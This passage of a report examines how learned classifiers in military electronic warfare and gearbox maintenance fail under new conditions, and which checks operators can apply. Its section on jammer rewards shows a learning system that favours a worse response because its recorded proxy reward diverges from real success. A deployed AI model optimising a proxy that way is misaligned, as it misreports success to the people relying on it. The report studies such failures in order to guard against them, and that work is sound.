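With separate antennas, each radio's signal reached the receiver by a different path. The networks evidently learned to recognise the paths, because their accuracy fell to chance once the paths changed. Even over a cable, which removes reflections, the networks lost most of their accuracy overnight.

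AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, found that switching radios off and on can also cause errors. Using six transmitters and one receiver, they got nearly 100% accuracy when they left the radios running between the training and test recordings, but about 50% when they switched them off and on. Accuracy also fell when the radios were connected by cable. Theyha switched off both the transmitters and the receiver, so the result doesn't establish which had changed. In military use both would probably change, since radar crews switch off their radars to avoid attack and an aircraft's receiver is off between flights.

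More recent networks have the same weakness. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustAgent-RFF*, tested six of them on five sets of civilian radio signals. The table shows one transformer's accuracy in familiar and new conditions, and the average drop in accuracy for all six networks.

| Dataset | Transmitters | What changed | Transformer, familiar conditions | Transformer, new conditions | Average loss, six networks (percentage points) |
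|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | 12 | Distance | 92.7% | 9.5% | 75 |
| WiSig | 120 | Day | 88.3% | 48.9% | 45 |
| Bluetooth | 18 | Location | 99.0% | 47.6% | 35 |
| LoRa | 25 | Day | 60.7% | 23.5% | 34 |
| NetSTAR | 20 | Day | 46.6% | 52.7% | 5 |

Across all the comparisons, the average loss was 38.7 percentage points. Every transmitter in the tests had also been in the training data, so unknown emitters do not explain the errors. The most striking case is ORACLE, whose training signals came from distances of 8, 20, 32 and 50 units and whose test signals came from 14, 26, 38 and 44. Although every test distance fell between two training distances, the transformer did little better than guessing, which would be right 8% of the time.

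NetSTAR is the exception. Its signals also came from different days, but two of the six networks did slightly better on the new days than on the old ones. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the data and can't be inferred from accuracy in familiar conditions.

The networks were often confident when they were wrong. Among predictions made with at least 90% confidence in the new conditions, 84% were wrong on ORACLE and 3% on NetSTAR. The average over the five datasets was 40%. An aircrew that acted only on confident answers would have avoided few of the errors on ORACLE.

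There is less public evidence on radars. White, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *BladeSEI*, recorded radar pulses from 12 software-defined radios, bought as a single batch to keep the differences between them small. They used four receiver channels with different combinations of antenna and amplifier. They made one set of recordings, repeated it the next day, and made a third after warming the transmitters on a hot plate at 70°C. The work involved University College London, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

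White and colleagues' best network had an average F1 score above 0.98 across the 12 transmitters when the signal-to-noise ratio was 25 dB. At 10 dB it scored 0.71 on plain pulses and 0.57 on pulses with a rising frequency, and at 0 dB its score was close to chance. These scores come from one receiver channel and one session. Each transmitter's training and test pulses came from the same four-second recording, so the network could have relied on features peculiar to that recording. White and colleagues built the dataset for tests across days, channels and temperatures, but leave those tests to later work. Until someone runs them, we can infer little from the 0.98 about how well the network would recognise a radar on a second flight.

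### How far better training can help

The simplest of several ways to recover part of the lost accuracy is to train on more varied signals. In a test with 100 aircraft transponders, Al-Shawabka and colleagues' network identified 16% of transmissions when trained on strong signals and tested on weak ones, and 89% when trained on weak signals and tested on strong ones. Rohde & Schwarz recommend real recordings partly because the recordings contain interference, fading and reflections that a clean simulation leaves out.

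Training on signals from more receivers also helps. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, trained networks to distinguish six Wi-Fi transmitters and tested them on receivers not used in training. With ordinary training, accuracy ranged from 60% with one pair of training receivers to 77% with one set of five. Their method, which penalises the network for keeping information about the receiver, scored between 69% and 81%. Guessing would score about 17%, but even at best the network still got about one answer in five wrong.

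A few samples from the new receiver can help more. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that adapts to a new receiver using a handful of labelled and unlabelled samples. It reached 81.5% on the same day and 81.3% on a different day, so the loss between days is not inevitable. However, the method was still weak at rejecting unknown transmitters for some pairs of receivers. It also needs labelled samples from the new receiver, which an air force would have to obtain without the cooperation of an opposing radar crew.

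He and colleagues avoid this difficulty by calibrating one receiver against another. Both receivers record the same transmitter, and a small network learns to convert one recording into the other. The transmitter could be a friendly one, so this step needs no cooperation from an opponent. In simulations with 12 Wi-Fi transmitters, the complete method was right more than 90% of the time at 24 dB, which is a strong signal. However, it cancels the effects of the path by using symbols that repeat at the start of every Wi-Fi message, and an unfamiliar radar may send nothing equivalent.

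### Deliberate deception

Reflections and temperature vary regardless of the classifier, but an opponent can choose a signal specifically to mislead it. Adding a weak signal may be enough because, as with tampered maintenance readings, small changes that all push the score in the same direction add up, while random noise mostly cancels out. In a pulse of 1,000 equally weighted numbers, deliberate changes move the score about 32 times as far as random noise of the same size.

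*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) studies such attacks on radars that use deep learning to recognise jamming, and explains why they are harder outside a computer. Attackers cannot see inside the opponent's model, so they have to prepare against a substitute, and a change that fools the substitute may not fool the original. Attackers also usually work on stored digital signals, whereas a real radar first passes each signal through its own electronics and processing. Success on stored signals therefore probably overstates what an attacker could do in the field. But the study aims to overcome both obstacles, so designers can't rely on them indefinitely.

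Training on altered signals is one defence, but it has the same limit as it does for maintenance data. A classifier that combines evidence from several receivers may also be harder to fool, because a signal prepared for one receiver reaches the others by different paths.

An opponent can use decoys to mislead a classifier without knowing how it works. White and colleagues point out that a single software-defined transmitter could imitate several radars operating at once. Suppose an opponent has one missile battery and four cheap transmitters that copy its radar. A classifier that identifies the waveform perfectly will report five batteries, four of which do not exist.

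Specific emitter identification could help here, because a transmitter's hardware imperfections are hard to copy. *IriSig-Spoof* (2026) tested this on satellite signals, using four days of genuine signals for training. The test set combined genuine signals from a fifth day with false ones from a transmitter that was not in the training data. With a threshold set to reject about 5% of genuine signals, the method best at detecting false signals rejected about 86% of them. Another method was better at identifying which satellite had sent a genuine signal, so designers may have to choose which kind of error to reduce. A satellite's owner can record its signals for days in advance to train such a system, but an air force may never have heard the real battery's radar.

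An opponent can also deliberately mislead systems that learn from its behavior. A country that hides its reserve modes in peacetime could go further and broadcast signals it never intends to use in war, so that other countries train their classifiers on them. In combat, a radar crew who suspected they faced a learning jammer could change mode after a poor response, as if it had worked. In the earlier example, the jammer rated responses A, B and C at 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. If it tried C twice and the crew changed mode both times, its estimate for C would rise to 0.52 and then 0.62, above its estimate for A. These possibilities are inferences from how the systems learn, not reports of what any force has done.

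### A reward that favours the worse response

A jammer can learn to favor the wrong response even when nobody is trying to deceive it. Suppose response A corrupts a radar's measurements so subtly that the operator often doesn't notice and carries on. Response B makes the interference obvious, so the operator tends to change mode at once, whether or not the radar has lost the aircraft. The jammer counts a change of mode as a success. The table shows the results of using each response 100 times.

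| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 60 | 30 |
| Real successes followed by a change of mode | 30 | 25 |
| Failures followed by a change of mode | 10 | 45 |
| Rewards the jammer records | 40 | 70 |

The jammer's estimates move towards 0.40 for A and 0.70 for B, so it settles on B. Its recorded success rate is 70%, but its real success rate has fallen from 60% to 30%.

More experience makes this error more certain. After one trial of each response, there is a 12% chance that A has earned a reward and B has not, which would lead the jammer to prefer A. After 400 trials of each, the random error in a simple average is about two percentage points, too small to obscure the 30-point gap. A mathematical guarantee of low regret would not help either, because regret in such a guarantee is calculated from recorded rewards, and by that measure the jammer is doing almost as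 well as possible.

Engineers could correct the estimates if they knew how often the sign follows a success and how often it follows a failure. Let a and b be those two rates for a given response, and let q be the share of trials in which the sign appears. The real success rate is:

s = (q − b) / (a − b)

For response B, a is 25/30, or 83%, and b is 45/70, or 64%. With q at 70%, the formula gives the correct success rate of 30%. But the result is sensitive to small errors, and engineers who put b at 60% would calculate a success rate of 43%. They could measure a and b on a test range, where they can read the radar's own display, but an opposing crew may react differently from the crew on the range. They would also need to measure the rates for response A separately, since applying the same correction to both responses would leave B in first place.

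### Interference with friendly and civilian systems

A jammer's reward normally measures only its effect on the target. Suppose two responses work equally well against a radar, but one spreads its energy over a wider band and also disrupts an allied radio. The jammer could learn to use either one unless engineers had penalized the disruption in the reward or forbidden the wider response.

Including the harm is difficult because many of the affected receivers, such as those used for satellite navigation, transmit nothing, so a jammer can't detect that it has disrupted them. Jamming power also falls with the square of distance, so a receiver 5 kilometres away picks up 100 times as much as a target radar 50 kilometres away, if the jammer's antenna points equally at both. The jammer might even harm its own side's electronic warfare. Rohde & Schwarz note that platforms sharing information about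 emitters need a common time reference, such as GPS, which is vulnerable to jamming.

Engineers guard against this during development. Rohde & Schwarz suggests testing systems that transmit through antennas in a shielded chamber, which keeps their emissions from getting out. On a mission, planners would have to rely on limits that the learning process cannot change, such as prohibited frequencies, directions and power levels, but these protect only the users that planners know about.

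If an allied ship has a new radar that isn't in the training data, the classifier may label it as the hostile radar it most resembles, and the jammer may then jam it with a response chosen for that threat. This is an inference from the softmax example, and this report has no public figures on how often learned jammers have disrupted friendly or civilian equipment.

### Adaptive systems that react to each other

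Researchers, including Xie and colleagues, have tested learning radars against learning jammers in the laboratory. There is much less evidence about how several such systems interact in the field, so the following examples are inferences from the learning rules.

Suppose a jammer rates response A at 0.90 and response B at 0.50, and the radar then adapts so that A stops working. With a step size of 0.2, three failures lower A's rating to 0.72, 0.58 and then 0.46, and the jammer switches to B only after the third. If the radar needs just two or three pulses to adapt again, the jammer may keep switching to each response as it stops working. A larger step size would speed up the switch but also give a single misleading result more weight.

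Systems on the same side can also interfere with each other's learning. Suppose two aircraft jam the same radar at once. The first aircraft's response makes the radar lose its target, and the second's does nothing. Both jammers detect the radar changing mode and record a success, so the second learns to repeat a useless response and might use it later when flying alone. Aircraft could avoid some of these errors by sharing a record of what each transmitted and when.

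A wrong label or an unexpected response could also worsen a crisis. If a jammer mistook a border surveillance radar for a missile battery's radar and jammed it, the radar's owners might think an air strike was coming. Their automated systems might respond before anyone on either side realized the label was wrong.

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, concludes that the speed and opacity of military AI leave more room for misperception and miscalculation, and that commanders may find it hard to tell foreign interference from a malfunction. A crew whose radar display suddenly filled with noise would have to work out which of the two was the cause. The study based these conclusions on interviews, scenarios and a workshop, not on observed incidents.

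However, workshop participants in the same study preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missile strikes or cyber operations when responding to an imaginary attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. According to the study, escalation is likely to depend more on physical damage and casualties than on whether a system uses AI. By that reasoning, a brief episode of mistaken jamming might have no consequences, but the same mistake would be far more serious if it led to a missile launch or the loss of an airliner.

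### Would a fixed library do better?

Supporters of cognitive electronic warfare can reply that a fixed library also fails on a new signal, and that updating it takes far longer than the seconds or minutes Vedula and colleagues think a crew may have. With so little time, a crew may be better off with an uncertain answer than with none.

A library can also give a wrong answer. The earlier example had an entry for a hostile radar at 9.4 gigahertz with 1,000 pulses a second. If a new harbour radar used 9.41 gigahertz and 998 pulses a second, the library would wrongly match it to that entry. It would also match decoys that copy the listed values. The large losses of accuracy in the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth experiments are not a fair measure of the choice between a library and a learned classifier, because an ordinary threat library is not designed to distinguish individual transmitters of the same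 model.

The usefulness of a learned classifier's guesses depends on how common hostile radars are where the aircraft is flying. Suppose that, among unfamiliar signals, the classifier labels 75% of hostile radars and 30% of harmless ones as threats. In wartime, 20 of every 100 unfamiliar radars near the coast might be hostile. The classifier would then produce 15 correct warnings and 24 false ones, and a crew with no other information might reasonably act on them. On a peacetime patrol, perhaps one in 100 would be hostile. The classifier would still produce about 30 false warnings, and only about one warning in 40 would be correct. A library that reported "no match" for all 100 would miss the one hostile radar, but it would also avoid the false warnings that could lead the crew to jam harmless radars.

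An air force can use both. Software could check the library first, pass only unmatched signals to the learned classifier, and mark the classifier's answers differently. The crew would then know whether "missile battery" meant that the signal matched a recorded radar or only that it was the closest available label.

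## How can an operator check an output without perceiving the signal?

A mechanic who cannot feel a faint vibration can still look for the crack that would cause it, and an aircrew who cannot sense a radar's pulses can find out where they come from. These checks are most useful when they don't share the model's sensors, training data or assumptions, because they are then unlikely to repeat its mistakes. Opening the gearbox is an independent check in this sense, unlike reading the probability beside the warning, which the same model produced.

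### Looking inside the gearbox

A borescope is a thin camera that a mechanic feeds through a small opening to look for chipped gear teeth or flaking surfaces without removing the gearbox. It can't reach every part or show a crack below the surface, like the one that broke the EC225's planet gear in 2016.

Mechanics can also check the oil for metal, but they have to look in the right place. In the Airbus test where magnetic plugs caught only 12% of the debris, a sensor fitted in the oil line for the test detected 38.6%, according to Aerossurance's *Super Puma Epicyclic Gear Health Monitoring Background*. Airbus thought that 44% was in the oil filter, but Norwegian investigators later doubted this because particles also collect in the oil cooler. When Airbus cleaned the crashed helicopter's cooler ten times, it recovered five flakes of the planet gears' steel, with a total area of 4.69 square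 millimetres, and another 18 square millimetres of the same steel in pieces too damaged to classify. Some of this metal may have come loose only when the gearbox broke up.

A laboratory can identify a particle's alloy from the X-rays it gives off under an electron beam. In 2009, this could have shown engineers that the piece they mistook for plating came from G-REDL's gear. But the smallest particles from the 2016 accident were too dirty and irregular to give a firm result, and technicians had to set larger ones in epoxy and polish them before testing.

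Opening a removed gearbox is the best way to check a prediction about it, although the result comes too late to inform the decision to remove it. Engineers should record beforehand which part the model predicts will fail, how and when. The mechanic who inspects the gearbox should not know whether the model flagged it, since people search harder for damage they expect. GAO notes that predictive maintenance relies on a continuous feedback loop, and in that loop the inspection findings show whether the model was right.

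Mechanics also need to open some gearboxes that the model did not flag, or they cannot count the damaged ones it missed. If they open 60 and find no damage, as many as 5% of unflagged gearboxes could still be damaged, because at that rate a sample of 60 would contain no damaged gearboxes about one time in 20.

Engineers should score a monitoring system separately for each component. When the UK Civil Aviation Authority reviewed the first six years of vibration monitoring on helicopters, from 1991 to 1997, it found higher success rates for the small gearboxes near the tail than for planet gears. An overall score would have hidden the weakness with planet gears, which mattered most in the later accidents.

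### Locating and recording the emitter

An aircrew can partly check one receiver against another, much as a mechanic can compare two sensors. White and colleagues recorded each radar pulse on four receiver channels and treated pulses that arrived within 2 microseconds of each other as the same pulse. A pulse that appears on only one channel may come from a fault in that channel. But antennas mounted side by side pick up the same reflections, so a receiver on another aircraft is a better check. If both aircraft carry the same classifier, they may still make the same mistake, such as labelling a new harbour radar a missile battery.

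Direction finding does not use the classifier. A direction finder measures the angle from which pulses arrive, and two bearings taken from different places cross at the emitter. Suppose two aircraft fly side by side, 10 kilometres apart, and the radar is 50 kilometres straight ahead of one of them. Their bearings differ by about 11 degrees. If each bearing is off by about 1 degree, the calculated position will be off by roughly 1 kilometre sideways and roughly 6 kilometres in range. A single aircraft could take both bearings, but at 300 metres a second it would need 33 seconds to fly the 10 kilometres between the two positions.

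If the bearings cross in open water, the source cannot be a missile battery on trucks. If the possible area includes both a harbour and the hills behind it, the crew need other evidence, such as a recent satellite photograph of launchers. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND study for the US Air Force on how analysts combine several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. It argues that analysts who understand the limits of a system's training data can anticipate its errors. A crew who knew that their classifier had never been trained on harbour radars would have good reason to doubt its label near a port.

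Other intelligence is an independent check on a classifier's output only if it has a different origin. A database may list a missile battery in the same place only because another aircraft's copy of the same classifier reported one there last week. If that report was wrong, the entry repeats the mistake, so databases should record how each report was made.

Recordings let analysts spend hours examining a signal after the mission, with better computers and newer libraries. White and colleagues stored each pulse as 8,192 samples, including some noise before and after it. At four bytes a sample, recording the pulses from a radar that sends 1,000 a second would take about 120 gigabytes an hour. Recording everything at the same sampling rate would take about 1.7 terabytes an hour. Storing only detected pulses saves space but loses any the detector missed, so an air force would need some continuous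 recordings to measure misses.

### Physical limits and simpler models

Operators can check whether an output is physically possible, even without new evidence. Engineers often assume that a ball bearing's fatigue life falls with the cube of its load. Suppose a bearing should last 5,000 hours under normal load, and a model estimates that it lost half its life in the last ten hours. Ten hours would normally use 0.2% of its life, so it would have to wear 250 times as fast as usual, which would take 6.3 times the normal load. If the flight recorder shows no more than 1.3 times the normal load, heavy flying cannot explain the estimate.

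The warning could still be right, because the bearing might have a flaw in its steel, like the Osprey gear that failed in New Mexico, or grit in its oil. But the mechanic now knows to look for those causes, or for a faulty sensor, instead of ordinary wear.

An operator can also check the timing of a vibration. The damaged tooth in the earlier example should knock once per turn of its shaft, or 100 times a second. If the knocks come 60 times a second, something else is causing them.

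A simple fixed limit can also catch errors in a learned one. According to Aerossurance, the Super Puma's monitoring software sets "learned thresholds" from the average and spread of a part's own readings, typically over its first 25 flight hours. A gearbox that was already damaged when mechanics fitted it would therefore get a high threshold. The manufacturer's fixed thresholds avoid this problem because they don't depend on the individual gearbox. Warren and colleagues similarly find that expert systems, an older kind of AI that usually follows rules written by people, can still play an important role.

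For a radar, the curve of the Earth sets one limit. If the heights of the receiver and the radar antenna are h₁ and h₂ metres, the greatest distance in kilometres at which one can normally receive the other is about:

d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

An aircraft at 1,000 metres can receive a radar 10 metres above the sea from up to about 143 kilometres away. If direction finding puts a supposed ground radar at 250 kilometres, the position or the label is probably wrong, although unusual weather can bend radio waves further.

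Signal strength also limits which radars could be the source, because it falls with the square of distance. If a signal comes from 50 kilometres away but is 100 times stronger than the claimed radar could produce at that distance, that radar would have to be within 5 kilometres to account for it. A weak signal rules out much less, since the radar may be pointing its beam elsewhere.

Checks like these can show that a label is impossible, but not that it is correct, because a decoy transmitting at the right strength from a suitable hill would pass them all.

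### Why agreement between two models may mean little

An operator can check an output against a second model, but agreement adds little if the two models tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model is wrong in 10% of cases, and they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases and both are right in 81%, so an answer they agree on is wrong 1.2% of the time. But if they learned from the same data, both might be wrong in 8% of cases and right in 88%. An answer they agree on would then be wrong 8.3% of the time, hardly better than the 10% error rate of one model alone.

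In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) trained models to predict buildings' heating needs, then tested them on buildings with more glass than any in the training data. Two methods based on decision trees both predicted an average of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, when the true figure was 25.4. They agreed because a decision tree cannot follow a trend beyond its training data, so both gave predictions learned from the most heavily glazed buildings in that data.

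The study also tested groups of five neural networks that shared training data but started from different random weights. The more the networks disagree, the wider the range they give for the answer. These ranges were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, and did so 96% of the time in familiar conditions but only 60% in new ones. The networks still tended to disagree more where their errors were larger. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but an output still needs checking when the networks agree. Agreement with a model trained on another fleet, or one that uses oil debris instead of vibration, would be stronger evidence that the output is correct.

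### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to adjust a model's stated uncertainty. It returns a set of labels, rather than just one, that should include the right label a chosen share of the time. *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (2022) was an early application of the method to radio, including recognising a signal's modulation.

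Suppose engineers have 99 recordings of known radars that they did not use for training, and want the software to return a set of labels that includes the right one 90% of the time. They run the classifier on each recording and calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. They use the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. For a new signal, the software returns every label whose error score is no higher than the cutoff.

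If the cutoff is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. A signal with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% for three types of radar would get the first two labels. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) gives the general rule. With n calibration cases and an allowed error rate of α, engineers use the kth smallest score, where k is the following number rounded up:

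k = (n + 1) × (1 − α)

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9, or 90.

If the new signal comes from the same source of cases as the 99 recordings, the error score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In at least 90 of those places the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the set includes the correct label at least 90% of the time, however poor the classifier is. The method assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect how likely they are.

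A poor classifier is still a problem because it produces large sets. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) points out that the method guarantees valid sets but not informative ones. For example, a set that contains every type of radar always includes the correct one, but it doesn't help the crew identify the radar.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose 5 of every 100 radars are hostile. If the sets include the correct label for 90 of the 95 harmless radars and for none of the hostile ones, they still meet the 90% target. Engineers can prevent this by calculating a separate cutoff for each type of radar, but a 99% target then requires at least 99 recordings of each hostile type. With fewer, the software has to include that type's label in every set. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) did not use separate cutoffs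 because it had too few labelled galaxies.

That study also notes that when experts vote on the correct labels, the guarantee applies to their votes, not the truth. The same would be true of radar recordings that intelligence analysts had labelled by judgement. If they mislabelled a decoy as a missile battery, the software would count "missile battery" as correct.

### What new conditions do to the guarantee

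For remaining useful life, conformal prediction gives a range instead of a set of labels. If the 90th smallest of 99 errors is 300 hours, an estimate of 1,000 hours becomes a range from 700 to 1,300 hours. Lawal and colleagues tested such ranges on seven engineering datasets, aiming for 95% of the ranges to contain the true value. The table shows how often they did. In the "moderate change" tests, the new cases overlapped with the training data but had a different mix. In the "new conditions" tests, the training data contained few or no similar cases.

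| Method | Familiar conditions | Moderate change | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, with ranges of equal width | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Conformal, with width based on the predicted spread | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Conformal, with width based on a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Five neural networks, not conformal | 96% | 91% | 60% |

The Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data, did best in new conditions largely because its predicted ranges were so wide. On average, they covered two-thirds of the full span of values in the data. A prediction that a gearbox will last between 100 and 3,000 hours is probably right but of little use to a maintainer.

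The size of the loss depends on what has changed. For NASA's simulated engines, one of the seven datasets, Lawal and colleagues trained on engines with compressor faults, then tested on a set that also included fan faults. The equal-width ranges still contained the true remaining life 94% of the time. Some test engines had the compressor fault seen in training, which probably helped.

Users can't easily predict how much coverage (the share of prediction sets that include the right answer) they will lose. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain tasks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some lost less than 1% of their coverage and others more than 70%. Standard tests detected a change in the data for all eight tasks, but the results barely correlated with how much coverage each task lost. Planners who forecast spare parts could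 face the same problem when a war begins.

Maintenance data can also break the guarantee without any change in conditions, because 99 readings from one gearbox are not 99 independent cases. On the simulated engines, Lawal and colleagues compared calibrating on whole engines the model had not seen with calibrating on readings picked at random. Using random readings cut the coverage of the equal-width ranges from 96% to 90% overall, and from 90% to 78% in the worst-covered band of remaining life. The model had already trained on other readings from the same engines, so its errors on the random readings looked too small.

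*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a correction that restores the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new conditions. The correction requires engineers to know or estimate how much more common each kind of case has become, which they cannot do for a wartime reserve mode that they have never recorded. An opponent who has worked out how the classifier behaves could also transmit only signals that it gets badly wrong, and coverage could then fall to zero regardless of the calibration data.

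### Unfamiliar inputs and abstention

An operator can use a separate test to check whether an input resembles the training data. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* describes unknown emitter detection as a way to flag signals that fit no known profile before another system mislabels them. One method uses a network like Agnihotri and Kaur's to turn each pulse into 128 numbers, then measures the distance from the new pulse's numbers to those of the nearest known pulse. If engineers measure this distance for 99 known signals and set the limit at the 95th smallest, the test will wrongly flag about 5% of known signals.

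Nobody can calculate in advance what share of unknown signals the test will catch, because that depends on how closely those signals resemble known ones. The test also relies on the features the network extracts, so it will miss a new radar if the network has discarded the detail that distinguishes that radar from known ones.

*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) tested several methods on radar images, training them on seven categories and then adding unknown ones. Every method then did worse, but those that were better at recognising known categories also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* explains that changing the receiver can also disrupt the test, because the new hardware distorts both the boundaries between known transmitters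 and the confidence values used to reject unknown ones. Technicians who replace a receiver should therefore recheck the confidence limit for rejecting unknown transmitters.

A system that detects an unfamiliar input can abstain from answering. Lawal and colleagues tested a version of conformal prediction that abstains when too few calibration cases resemble the new one. In new conditions, it abstained 85% of the time on average. On the engines with unfamiliar faults, it abstained 37% of the time, and its ranges contained the true value in 97% of the remaining cases. But frequent abstention did not make the remaining answers reliable on a test of old concrete, where it answered only 3% of the time and only 67% of those answers were right.

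That method also needs a batch of unlabelled examples from the new conditions to compare with the old examples. A squadron that moves to a desert could collect such a batch in a few weeks, but an aircrew who have just received their first pulses from an unknown radar would not yet have one.

Abstention helps only if people know what to do next. For a gearbox, the safe default might be to inspect it and keep to the ordinary replacement schedule. For a radar, it might be to report an unidentified emitter and its bearing, stay out of range of the missiles it might guide, and not jam it. If a missile is already approaching, doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice, so planners have to set defaults for different situations before the mission. The display should show "unidentified" rather than a blank space, which could look like "no threat".

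### Explanations of the model's reasoning

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output. In the earlier gearbox example, the rise in kurtosis from 3 to 8.7 accounted for the entire 2.85 increase in the score. Contributions are harder to separate in a neural network, so software often alters or hides parts of the input and measures how much the output changes. For a radar signal, it might highlight the parts of a spectrogram that affect the label most.

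An explanation can expose a bad reason for an answer. If a classifier's label depends mostly on a patch of the spectrogram that contains only background noise, it may have learned to recognise the recording session instead of the radar. But the explanation describes the model, not the gearbox or the radar, so an attribution that points to a sharp rise in kurtosis looks the same whether the cause is a cracked gear tooth or a loose sensor. The survey *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2024) also notes that designers rarely tailor explanations to a particular audience, such as mechanics.

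Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, tested whether explanations help people catch wrong outputs in a maintenance task. They asked 24 chemical engineering students to judge the condition of a valve, a pump and a cooler in a hydraulic system. A decision aid suggested an answer in each of 48 trials, and 8 of its answers were wrong. In some trials it also showed the weight it gave to each sensor reading, the rules it had followed, or both.

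None of these explanations significantly changed how often the students rejected wrong answers. However, each student saw only two wrong answers with each type of display, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. With the display of weights, the estimated odds of rejecting a wrong answer were 1.43 times as high as with no explanation, but given the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.4. The students could also look up the sensor readings and work out the answer themselves, which crews and mechanics often cannot do.

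Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran larger experiments with people doing their own kind of work. Siemens factory workers looked for defects in pictures of electronic products, and 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. All participants saw a score from an AI system, and half also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced that score.

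| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: overall accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Factory workers: wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: overall accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Radiologists: wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The accuracy figures weight images with and without a defect or lesion equally. Heatmaps raised accuracy in both groups, but only the factory workers got better at catching wrong outputs. The radiologists improved because they accepted more correct outputs. The factory workers also had a picture of a faultless product for comparison, so when a heatmap marked a spot, they could see whether anything was wrong there. A pilot cannot check a highlighted patch on a spectrogram this way. A trained signals analyst might do better, but neither experiment tested that.

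*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles with 7,706 participants. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Offering several possible labels may not protect people from bad advice either. In *AISIM*, a study of doctors using an AI assistant, the doctors saw its top three suggestions. When all three were wrong, the odds that their diagnosis agreed with the suggestions were 3.8 times as high as without the assistant. Those suggestions were not conformal sets, but an aircrew who see "missile battery or warship" may likewise stop considering a harbour radar.

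### A gearbox warning with six hours before the next flight

Suppose a model gives a gearbox a 10% chance of failing in the next 50 flying hours because its kurtosis has jumped to 8.7. The helicopter is due to fly in six hours. The times and findings below are invented, but they show which checks could be done before the flight.

| Check | Time needed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Search the log for a recent sensor change | 10 minutes | None |
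| Look at the timing of the knocks | 20 minutes | One per turn of the shaft, as a damaged tooth would cause |
| Run the gearbox again with a second sensor | 1 hour | The same knocks |
| Inspect the magnetic plugs and oil filter | 1 hour | No metal |
| Inspect the gears with a borescope | 2 hours | No visible damage |
| Send oil to a laboratory | 1 day | Too late for this flight |
| Open the gearbox at a depot | Weeks | Too late for this flight |

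The first three checks make a sensor fault unlikely. The next two found no damage, which is reassuring only if they would probably have detected it. Suppose a borescope finds 60% of failing gearboxes and the plugs and filter find 30%, independently of each other. The clean borescope result lowers the chance of failure from 10% to 4.3%, and the clean plugs and filter lower it further, to 3.0%. That is still above the 1% threshold calculated earlier, so the mechanics should replace the gearbox. A single inspection would have to find more than 91% of failing gearboxes before a clean result could justify the flight.

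The decision would be different if the log showed that someone had replaced the first sensor the day before, and the second sensor recorded no knocks. The mechanics would have a specific explanation for the warning. They could fix the first sensor, repeat the measurement and probably let the helicopter fly. If they do replace the gearbox, the depot should still open it to check whether the prediction was right.

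### A radar label with ten seconds to respond

Now suppose the aircrew near the defended coast have ten seconds. Their classifier gives a 94% probability that the pulses come from a missile battery, but they come from a new harbour radar. Again, the times and findings are illustrative.

| Check | Time needed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Search the threat library | Milliseconds | No match |
| Test for unfamiliar signals | Milliseconds | Further from known signals than 97 of 99 reference signals |
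| Calculate a conformal set | Milliseconds | "Missile battery" only |
| Combine bearings with a second aircraft | 2 seconds | On the coast, 50 kilometres away, give or take 6 |
| Compare with the horizon and expected power | Milliseconds after locating it | A missile battery is possible |
| Search stored intelligence for that area | 1 second | A harbour, but no known battery |
| Ask an analyst to examine the signal | Minutes | Too late |
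| Study the recording | After landing | Too late |

Software has to run these checks because the crew have time to read only the result. The conformal set seems to support the label, but its guarantee applies only to signals like those in the calibration data, and the second check suggests that this signal is different. The display should therefore show "unidentified, closest match missile battery" and leave out the 94%. Unless another sensor detects a launch, the crew could turn away, warn other aircraft and keep recording the signal without jamming it.

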